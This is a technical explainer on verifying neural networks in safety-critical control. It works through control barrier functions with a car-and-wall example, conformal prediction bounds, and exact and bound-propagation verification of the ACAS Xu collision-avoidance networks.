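# Verifying Learned Prediction in Safety-Critical Control

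## What has to be proved when a controller relies on a learned prediction

A controller is the program that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors, brakes or rudders. For most of the history of control engineering, engineers derived that program from equations they could inspect. Robots, road vehicles and aircraft increasingly act on the output of a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of parameters that a training procedure has fitted to data. These networks often work very well, but they also fail in ways that nobody can identify by inspecting the parameters. Where a wrong command can injure someone, good average behaviour is not enough assurance. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this fragility to the highly nonconvex problems that training has to solve, differences between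 the training data and the conditions of use, and a lack of robustness in the models. Verification is the attempt to establish, before or during operation, that a machine will stay out of danger, and to state exactly what that claim depends on.

### The control loop and the networks in it

The state x of a machine is the list of numbers that fixes how it will move next, such as its position and speed. Sensors deliver a measurement of the state, often a partial and noisy one like a camera image. From the measurement the controller computes an action u, or control input. The dynamics, meaning the physical law of the machine, then carry the state forward, and the sensors measure again. Much of the theory assumes dynamics of the form

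dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes how the state drifts by itself and g how the action pushes it. Plugging in a fixed rule u = π(x) closes the loop: the right-hand side now depends on x alone, and the starting state settles everything that follows. Computers act in steps, so many papers write x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) instead. The idea is the same.

The loop is also why a small average error proves little. A slightly wrong action moves the machine to a slightly unusual state, so the network receives a slightly unusual input and its next error may be larger.

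If a network replaces the controller π, the proof must show that the machine, running in closed loop with the network, never reaches a forbidden state from any permitted starting state.

It can also be a predictor, which supplies something the controller needs but cannot measure directly, such as the distance to an obstacle in an image, the next state after a given action, or the path of another car. For that last task, Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers that extrapolate from past observations, and warn that noise, distribution shifts and adversarial perturbations can make their predictions less reliable. Verifying a predictor requires establishing how far its predictions can be from what actually happens. Analyzing the network's weights is not enough, because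 they determine what the network predicts for each input, not where the other car actually goes. The proof also needs a physical model or data.

In its third role, a network can be the safety certificate itself. It assigns a number to each state, and the way that number behaves as the system moves between states proves that the system is safe. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys methods that train a certificate alongside the controller. A trained certificate is only a candidate until someone has checked its conditions at every relevant state.

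In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) combine a controller, a model of the dynamics and a certificate into a single function F of the state, then try to prove that F(x) > 0 for every state x in a box. Any of the three components may be a neural network.

### Staying inside the safe set

The system must never leave the safe set S. For a car approaching a wall, S contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least zero. S alone is not much use, because it includes states in which the car will inevitably hit the wall, such as when it is one metre away and approaching at highway speed.

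So we look for a smaller set C inside S that is control invariant, meaning that from every state in C, some sequence of admissible actions keeps the state in C forever. A machine that starts in C can therefore stay safe for all time.

Checking a condition on the boundary of C is enough to prove that the state stays in C for all time, without infinitely long simulations. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this result to Mitio Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s, which covers systems without inputs. Let h be a smooth function that is zero or positive exactly on C, with a gradient that does not vanish on the boundary. The state can never leave C if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. Leaving C would require h to decrease through zero, which this condition rules out.

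A barrier certificate puts this to work. It is a function of the state whose sign and rate of change prove that a system starting in a given region never reaches an unsafe state. In one common version, a function B is at most zero on the starting states, positive on the unsafe ones, and never increases along a trajectory. (Signs vary between authors. Dawson and colleagues make their h negative on the inside.)

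A control barrier function, or CBF, extends the idea to a system with an input. The function h must satisfy two requirements. The set C where h ≥ 0 must lie within S, and at every state in C some allowed action u must achieve

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ∇h is the gradient of h and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, in the simplest case multiplication by a positive constant. Read −α(h) as a speed limit on the way to the boundary. Deep inside C, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. With a constant α, a controller that always respects the limit keeps h above h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative. Ames and colleagues show that any controller that meets the condition and varies smoothly enough with the state (Lipschitz continuity is the technical term) keeps the state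 in C. If noise knocks the state slightly outside, the same condition drives it back, provided it also holds out there.

### A car and a wall

Let d be the distance to the wall in metres, v the speed towards it in metres per second, and u the rate of change of v. A human or automated driver can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², so u lies between −5 and 5. The dynamics are dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = u.

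The obvious candidate h = d fails. Its rate of change is −v, in which u does not appear, so at that instant no action can make any difference to whether the condition holds. Ames and colleagues describe a way round this: pick a fixed evasive manoeuvre, and let h be the smallest margin that the machine would have left if it carried out that manoeuvre from now on. Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so

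h = d − v²/10.

This is the distance left over after an emergency stop. The chain rule gives

dh/dt = −v − (v/5)u.

At d = 12 and v = 10, the stopping distance is 10 metres and h = 2. With α = 1, the condition is −10 − 2u ≥ −2, or u ≤ −4, so the car must already brake at 4 m/s² or harder. The same calculation at other distances, still at 10 m/s, gives the following.

| Distance d (m) | h (m) | Condition on u (m/s²) |
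|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | u ≤ −5 |
| 12 | 2 | u ≤ −4 |
| 15 | 5 | u ≤ −2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | u ≤ 0 |
| 30 | 20 | u ≤ 5, no restriction |

α determines how early the braking starts. With α = 4, the controller can apply any u up to −1 in the state at 12 metres, and the car has to brake harder later.

The function h is valid if C lies inside the safe set and every state in C has an allowed action that satisfies the condition. The first requirement holds because h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ v²/10 ≥ 0. The second holds because full braking, u = −5, gives dh/dt = −v + v = 0, which is at least −h whenever h ≥ 0. This proves that h is valid, and the proof covers all of the infinitely many states in C.

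The example also shows why the term −α(h) is there. Older formulations required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in C, which *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) describes as too restrictive on the interior. For this car, the older condition is −v − (v/5)u ≥ 0, which forces u ≤ −5 at any forward speed, so the car would have to brake as hard as it can even with the wall a kilometre away.

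Suppose a network learns the certificate from data but slightly underestimates the stopping distance, giving h = d − v²/12. Under full braking, h changes at the rate −v + 5v/6 = −v/6, which is negative whenever the car is moving, although the rate must not be negative on the boundary of C. Such a function can be right over nearly all of its domain and still certify states from which the car will crash. At 10 m/s, it puts the boundary at 8.33 metres, but the car needs 10 metres to stop. With α = 1, the condition fails at that speed for distances between 8.33 and 10 metres and holds at all greater distances.

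Checking a neural CBF, a control barrier function represented by a trained network, therefore means checking every state. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write the task as one logical formula. At each state in the safe set, either the network's output is negative or the CBF condition holds for some allowed input, and at each state outside the safe set the output is negative. If the formula is true, the network is a valid CBF. (A safety filter can then use it during operation, changing a proposed action only where the condition would otherwise fail.)

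### Proofs, probability bounds and tests

The argument for the original h was a proof that covered every state in a stated set. With a network in the formula, the algebra is too long for a person to do, so the proof needs a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a given set. Most verifiers compute guaranteed bounds on the output. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Of the two, only soundness is essential. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". An "unknown" result is not evidence of danger, because the bounds may have been too loose or the time too short.

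The scoring of the field's annual competition reflects the same priority. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. They also note that many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, so the result for a case very close to the limit can vary with the software. The organisers fixed the software version and set a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but they admit that the answers in such borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

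A bigger gap lies between the model and the machine. The proof for the car assumed that the brakes decelerate it at 5 m/s². If worn brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car at d = 12 and v = 10 needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at 2 m/s, even though h was positive and the proof was mathematically correct. Similarly, a proof that uses a learned dynamics model holds for the model, and it applies to the machine only if someone has also bounded the model's error.

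A probability bound limits the chance of a failure instead of ruling out failure in every case. It holds provided that future cases come from the same source as the data behind it. That data can come from the real machine, worn brakes included, and computing the bound requires no access to the network's internals. Lindemann and colleagues advocate this route because exhaustive methods struggle with the complexity of systems that have many learned parts. Li and colleagues are more hopeful about exhaustive proof, since a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of subregions at once. The disagreement is partly about size, because a certificate over two or six state variables has far fewer inputs than a policy that reads camera images.

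A test result records what happened in the runs carried out. One failure refutes a claim about all states, but successes are harder to interpret. Three hundred clean runs support a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, if the runs were independent draws from the conditions of later use (0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05). Without that assumption, the tester knows only about those three hundred runs. Someone who checks the condition of the optimistic certificate with v²/12 at 10 m/s, at random distances up to 100 metres, will find the flaw on about one draw in sixty. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews evidence that some robot policies with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

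### Split conformal prediction

The commonest way to get a probability bound for a learned predictor is conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out data into a bound on the next error. The split version keeps the data for training apart from the data for calibration. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure, and it is short. Train the predictor on one part of the data. On the n cases of the other part, compute a score that is large when the prediction is bad. Sort the scores, and take the k-th smallest, with

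k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up and α is now the permitted failure rate, which has nothing to do with the α in the barrier condition. The score of a new case will be no larger than this value with probability at least 1−α.

Suppose the car estimates its distance to the wall with a camera and a network, and the score is the number of metres by which the network overestimates. With n = 200 calibration cases and a target of 99%, (201)(0.99) = 198.99, which rounds up to k = 199, so the bound is the 199th smallest score, or the second largest. If that bound is 0.6 metres, the controller treats a reading of 12.6 metres as 12, and the car at 10 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², as in the table.

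The proof needs only counting. If the new case is of the same kind as the 200 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the joint ranking (leaving ties aside). It therefore lands among the lowest 199 with probability 199/201, which is slightly more than 0.99. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, though a poor network gets a large bound. There must also be enough data for k to be at most n, which requires n to be at least (1−α)/α. That is 99 cases for a 99% bound and 999 for a 99.9% bound. With fewer cases, the only valid bound is infinity.

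What "same kind" means is exchangeability: the joint distribution of all n+1 cases must stay the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. The condition excludes a good deal that engineers would like to do:

- calibrating in a simulator and driving on a road, or calibrating in summer and driving in snow;
- using 200 consecutive frames of one drive as the calibration set and then bounding the error on tomorrow's drive, since neighbouring frames resemble one another more than they resemble a new day;
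- letting the controller react to the bound. The car now brakes earlier than it did when the data came in, so the camera meets the wall at other speeds and distances.

Some of this can be repaired. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) aims for coverage of at least 1−α−η on non-exchangeable data, where the penalty η should be small. Someone must then justify a value for η, which may be the main difficulty for a robot in a new building.

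Even with exchangeable data, the 99% coverage guarantee is only an average over new cases and possible calibration sets. True coverage varies from one calibration set to another and, as Lindemann and colleagues set out, follows a beta distribution when the scores are continuous. With 200 calibration cases and a 99% target, about 40% of calibration sets give true coverage below 99%, and about 9% give less than 98%. The guarantee also averages over easy and hard conditions. If 5% of cases are foggy, a bound that fails in 20% of those cases and never otherwise still has 99% coverage overall. Guaranteeing coverage for each condition separately is impossible without further assumptions.

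A proof also has to specify what counts as one case. If each reading has a 1% chance of breaking the bound, the chance that at least one of the twenty readings in an approach breaks it could be as high as 20%. Treating the whole approach as one case and scoring it by its worst overestimate gives a bound that covers all readings in a new approach at once. Lindemann and colleagues do this on a small scale for a robot that must use noisy sensors to find two locations. They score each case by the larger of the two errors and aim for a bound that holds 95% of the time. Over 500 repetitions, it held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of cases with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples.

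### Action chunks and world models

The car has two state variables and one action at a time. Many current robots have more of both. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps images and a written instruction to robot actions. Developers build one by fine-tuning a network pretrained on images and text to output motor commands. Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa.

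Such policies usually emit an action chunk, a block of H consecutive actions a(t), a(t+1), …, a(t+H−1) computed from one observation. The practice began with a system called ACT, and Kadam and Parsa credit it with reducing the build-up of errors over time. Chunking also lets a network that computes a few times a second control a robot that needs tens of commands a second. The robot need not execute the whole chunk. In the notation of *ActProbe* (2026), it queries the policy again after s ≤ H steps, so consecutive chunks overlap by H − s steps. During the s steps between queries, new images don't affect the actions. If a chunk lets the car at 12 metres and 10 m/s coast, the car uses up its 2 metres of margin in 0.2 seconds, but a policy that runs three times a second produces its next chunk only after 0.33 seconds. A safety condition therefore has to hold at every state the machine passes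 through until new actions arrive, not just for the first action, and checking this requires predicting those states.

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states from the present ones and a proposed action. Many world models compress an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, predict how that list changes over time, and decode it back into an image when someone needs to view it. World-action models, such as the one inside *World Pilot* (2026), predict the evolution of the scene and a sequence of actions together. A generated future is one continuation produced by a world model, often a single sample among many possible ones. If it shows no collision, that is a test result from a model whose own error has not yet been established. A proof would require a safe set, which is hard to define on a latent state because no entry is labelled "distance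 to the wall". It would also require a guarantee over a set of images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Halving the range of each variable once gives four boxes to check for the car's two variables, and 2 to the power of 150,528 for the image.

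## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: exact verification of a small controller

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing a successor, ACAS X. Its variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, issues horizontal advisories to keep the present course or turn. A prototype of ACAS Xu built from neural networks became one of the most popular test cases for neural-network verifiers. The networks are small enough for exact methods, and their purpose is easy to state.

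### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) write in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. Networks trained to approximate the table need about 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write in *Reluplex* that the networks sometimes outperform the table because they vary continuously between its entries.

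Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder). Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values. That makes 45 networks. The other five quantities are the inputs of each network:

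- the distance between the aircraft;
- the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship;
- the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's;
- the ownship's speed;
- the intruder's speed.

The five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, 300 in all. Every unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, z).

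Developers had tested the earlier, table-based logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for the networks, because any finite set of tests can miss a region of inputs where a network fails.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

One property to verify is that "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, searches for an input that violates this property. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the set it covers.

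1. Bounds on the inputs express "directly ahead and approaching". The distance is 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the intruder is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, its heading is almost opposite, and the ownship and intruder fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second.
2. Four linear inequalities express the negated property: the score for clear of conflict is no higher than any of the other four.
3. Linear equations express the weighted sums. Each ReLU gets two variables, b for the value going in and f for the value coming out, and the condition f = max(0, b).

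Only the 300 ReLU conditions are nonlinear, and each has two linear cases. The unit is either active, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, or inactive, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0. Fixing the case for every unit leaves a system of linear constraints, which the simplex method solves efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex starts from values that may violate some bounds and ReLU conditions, and repairs the violations one at a time with the operations of the simplex method. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also tightens the bounds on the variables as it runs. If the bounds show that a unit's input b must be positive, the unit is active in every remaining solution and needs no split.

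Katz and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a toy network that has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output y. They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero. The algorithm raises y to 0.5, then the first unit's output to 0.5 so that the sum is right, then that unit's input to match, and finally x. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, so its output stays at zero. All constraints now hold, so the algorithm has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting either unit into cases.

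The next question is whether y can reach 1.5 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the bounds alone allow y = 2 and can't rule this out. Splitting the first unit into its active and inactive cases settles the question. If the unit is active, x is at least zero, the second unit outputs zero, and y = x ≤ 1. If it is inactive, x is at most zero and y = −x ≤ 1. In both cases y stays below 1.5, so no such x exists. The two units have four combinations of cases, but one split was enough because fixing the first unit also fixed the second. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units determined all the rest.

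### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries that had solutions, with a limit of four hours per query. Of the four satisfiability solvers, two solved none of the queries and two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

They then checked ten properties of the networks. Five of them show the range of outcomes.

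| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | proved for 1, counterexample for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: clear of conflict is never the best | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 hours |
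| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The developers judged the 35 counterexamples harmless. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

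The algorithm is sound in theory, but the implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, so a "proved" result could be wrong because of rounding error. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivot steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They say this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

The running times are now out of date. Li and colleagues say exact encodings scale poorly because they can make only limited use of graphics processors and parallel computation. Their own verifier uses linear bound propagation to bound the output with little computation, and splits a region only where the bounds are inconclusive.

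### Why the problem is hard, and for which networks

Katz and colleagues also prove that checking such properties is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because running the network once on a given input shows whether that input violates the property. It is NP-hard because a fast method for all ReLU networks would also give a fast method for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three literals with "or", such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

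The proof turns the formula into a network. Each logical variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three literals are 0, y is 0. If at least one is 1, y is 1, because the ReLU cuts off the excess. A final unit adds up the results for all n clauses. The sum equals n only if every clause is true, so the network can output n if and only if the formula has a solution.

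The proof also needs each network input to be exactly 0 or 1, but an input can be any number between them. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), with a small ε, and require its value to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition excludes nothing. At x = 0.5, for example, the expression is 0, which is allowed. Requiring the value to be exactly ε repairs the proof, since only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

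So unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some family of networks. A sound verifier can avoid this only by sometimes giving no answer. This worst-case result doesn't determine how long a particular trained network takes to verify. The networks in the proof have one input for each logical variable, and their weights encode a logic problem. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and approximates a fairly regular table. For the property of the approaching intruder, Reluplex needed about 1,240 splits per network.

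Even a small network can take a long time to verify, because the size of the input region matters at least as much as the size of the network. Katz and colleagues checked whether the advisory stays the same throughout a box around a given input. For one input, the check took 6 seconds with a box of radius 0.01 and four hours with a radius of 0.1, on the same 300-unit network. The strong-turn query that timed out in the table covered the network's entire input range.

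### One advisory is not a flight

All the properties so far are input-output (open-loop) properties, which constrain what a network outputs for a set of inputs at one moment. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, which depends on how the aircraft responds, what the network outputs a second later, and so on until the aircraft have passed each other.

A network can satisfy the property about the approaching intruder and still fail to prevent a near mid-air collision. The property covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. Even a strong turn would move the ownship sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision, defined as horizontal separation below 500 feet without vertical separation, is therefore unavoidable whatever the network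 outputs. The proof is correct and rules out a gross error, but it does not show that the system would have prevented the encounter from getting that far.

Katz and colleagues left verification of the closed loop to future work. Three years later, Clavière and colleagues noted that there was still no proof that no initial state can lead to a collision.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply that proof under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors, and follows each advisory exactly and immediately. A real system must also handle manoeuvring intruders, pilots who respond late and noisy measurements, but it should at least be safe without these difficulties.

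Their method starts from near-collision states and works backwards. They round the state to a grid before it enters the network, which leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its layers. They divide the near-collision states, together with the last advisory, into about 1.27 million cells. For each cell, they compute exactly which states lead into it one second later, and keep those in which the network would have issued the required advisory. They repeat this until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, outside the system's operating range. If the search reaches that distance, at least one encounter ends in a near collision even though the system handles it from the beginning.

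The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that ended in a near collision. Such encounters also ended in near collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, without rounding.

In one of them, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving away from its path, and the aircraft would miss each other without the system. When the intruder is still about 54,500 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn and keeps the ownship turning for most of the next minute. This takes the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other. Another encounter lasts 159 seconds and goes wrong near the end, when the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, so the input for its direction jumps from −π to π although the physical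 situation has barely changed. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump is the cause.

Random testing would have found some of these near collisions. In batches of 1.5 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran saw 17 near collisions on average, about one in 88,000. With the aircraft at different altitudes and converging vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch. In all 150 million same-altitude runs, no near collision involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, while the intruder in the 159-second encounter flies at 390 feet per second.

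The method also proved that, for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system has no path to a near collision. Checking the 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. To rely on this result, an aircraft would have to fly with the rounding step in place. The analysis also checks separation only once a second, and two aircraft closing at up to 2,400 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks.

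Julian and Kochenderfer had already verified the safety of two open-source imitations, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Their method can account for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, all of which Bak and Tran leave out. But the horizontal system had smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, and its analysis took 227 processor hours. At those two speeds, Bak and Tran's method also proves the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe, in about a minute. The counterexamples appear when the speeds can vary over the whole operating range.

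### A proof without a time limit

A closed-loop analysis that follows a machine for a fixed number of seconds cannot support a claim about all time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, get around this with a logic for programs that mix computer steps and differential equations. Its central kind of statement looks like this:

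start → [(controller; physics)*] safe.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean "after every possible run". So the formula means that if the system starts in a permitted state, it is safe after any number of control actions and the physical motion that follows each one.

Proving this formula directly for a network with hundreds of units is impractical. Teuber and colleagues first prove it for a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. They then prove that the network always picks a permitted action, so the envelope's safety carries over to the network.

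The car and the wall from the previous section show how this works. The car can still stop as long as d ≥ v²/10. If the controller acts every T seconds, the envelope can permit any acceleration u that leaves enough room to stop at the next decision:

d − vT − uT²/2 ≥ (v + uT)²/10,

as long as the car is still moving forwards by then. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, where coasting uses up the margin in 0.2 seconds, the inequality permits coasting if the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and forbids it if the controller acts only every 0.3 seconds. Full braking is always permitted. A verifier now has to show that for every d and v with d ≥ v²/10, the network's u satisfies the inequality. That is an input-output property, but it implies safety for all time, because each permitted action leads back to a state from which the same argument applies.

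This inequality contains squares, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curves between straight segments and pass the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. Some of the counterexamples it returns are artefacts of the approximation, so the method stays complete by checking the region around a counterexample with exact algebra. This check involves only the few input variables because a ReLU network is a linear function within that region.

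Teuber and colleagues applied the method to the VerticalCAS networks, which have 270 ReLUs and choose among nine advisories to climb, descend or refrain from either. They used an envelope that earlier work on ACAS X had proved safe. When the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", the networks are safe, and the proofs took 21 and 17 minutes respectively on a laptop processor. After each of the other six advisories they examined, the networks are unsafe. Listing all the unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per case and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. For each of the six, they give a concrete encounter that ends in a near collision. In one, the previous advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network then advises a descent, and the near collision follows six seconds later.

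In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours to prove one linear property of a single 300-unit network, and that property covered less than 0.1% of the range of intruder headings. Comparing this with later results shows only the general direction of progress, because the networks, properties and computers all differ.

The two safety proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, they found counterexamples even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".
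- The pilot complies, accelerating vertically at a quarter of gravity or more (a third for the strengthened advisories) until the aircraft reaches the advised range of vertical speeds.
- The encounter starts in a state from which the envelope guarantees safety.
- The analysis ignores clear-of-conflict advisories, as the earlier work on the envelope did. A network that wrongly outputs "clear of conflict" would not count as unsafe, and that is the very error that the property of the approaching intruder rules out.

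Teuber and colleagues tested the same approach on adaptive cruise control, where one car follows another. Their tool took 124 seconds to prove a retrained network safe for unlimited time over the whole relevant state space. They also tried four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of that space. Only one reached a verdict, and it proved safety for 0.1 seconds. Part of the advantage comes from the envelope, which already encodes facts about braking that the other tools must derive by simulating sets of states.

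They also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 steps without crashing, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The failures require particular sequences of gusts that almost never occur when the wind is random.

An envelope requires equations for the machine and a completed proof about them. Both exist for aircraft and cars with a few state variables. Teuber and colleagues had verified no network larger than 270 ReLUs, and they say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

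## A learned dynamics model bounded over several steps

For many robot tasks, such as pushing an object across a table, the equations that a control envelope requires are hard to write down. Engineers then record what happens and train a network to predict the next state from the present state and the action:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

A planner can try out a sequence of actions on the learned model f before the robot performs them. To prove that a plan avoids an obstacle from every starting state in some region, a verifier has to bound f's output over that region, use the bound as the next input to f, and repeat this for every step of the plan. Bounding a single step of a small model is now fairly routine. The difficulties are that the bounding must be repeated over several steps and that f may not match the real robot.

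### Dynamics, controller and property as one graph

The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, works on a computation graph. This is a formula split into elementary operations, with arrows showing which result goes into which operation. For example, ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 has four operations: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply the ReLU, add 3. A neural network can be split up the same way, and so can equations of motion, because the operations can include products, quotients, sines and exponentials.

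For the car and the wall, the controller network computes u from d and v, a few more operations compute the distance and speed T seconds later, and the last ones compute

F = d − vT − uT²/2 − (v + uT)²/10.

The condition F ≥ 0 is that of the control envelope from the previous section. The squares in F need no special preparation here because α,β-CROWN has built-in bounds for products. Using a learned model instead of the equations of motion only requires replacing some operations in the middle of the graph.

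The input region must be a box, but the states from which the car can still stop, d ≥ v²/10, have a curved boundary. Li and colleagues handle such sets by requiring the verifier to prove that, for every state in a surrounding box, either d < v²/10 or F ≥ 0.

### Linear bounds by hand

Linear bound propagation replaces each nonlinear operation with two straight lines, a lower line that never rises above the function and an upper line that never falls below it. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, the output is z if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0, so both lines are exact in these cases. If l is negative and u positive, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line is αz, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. (This is the α in the verifier's name, and it is unrelated to the ones in the barrier condition and conformal prediction.) For a sine, the lines are tangents and chords.

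Consider the toy network that illustrated Reluplex, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1. Its output is simply |x|, so the true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the bound on the sum is 2. This is correct but loose, because the two units share the same x and cannot both be at their maximum. The linear upper bounds are

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

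Adding them cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which is the exact answer. Reluplex had to split a unit into cases just to show that y stays below 1.5.

Now try to prove that y − 0.5x ≥ 0. This is true, with equality at x = 0. If the lower lines have slopes a and b, then

y − 0.5x ≥ ax − bx − 0.5x = (a − b − 0.5)x.

With both slopes at zero, the bound is −0.5x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1 and is too loose to complete the proof. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the bound is 0 everywhere, which completes the proof. Nobody can choose the slopes by hand in a large network, so α,β-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad choice only makes the bound looser.

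Branch and bound reaches the same result by splitting the input region at x = 0. The expression is 0.5x on the right half, where y = x, and −1.5x on the left half, where y = −x, so it is never negative. Each ReLU is linear on each half, so its bounding lines are exact and the choice of slopes no longer affects the result.

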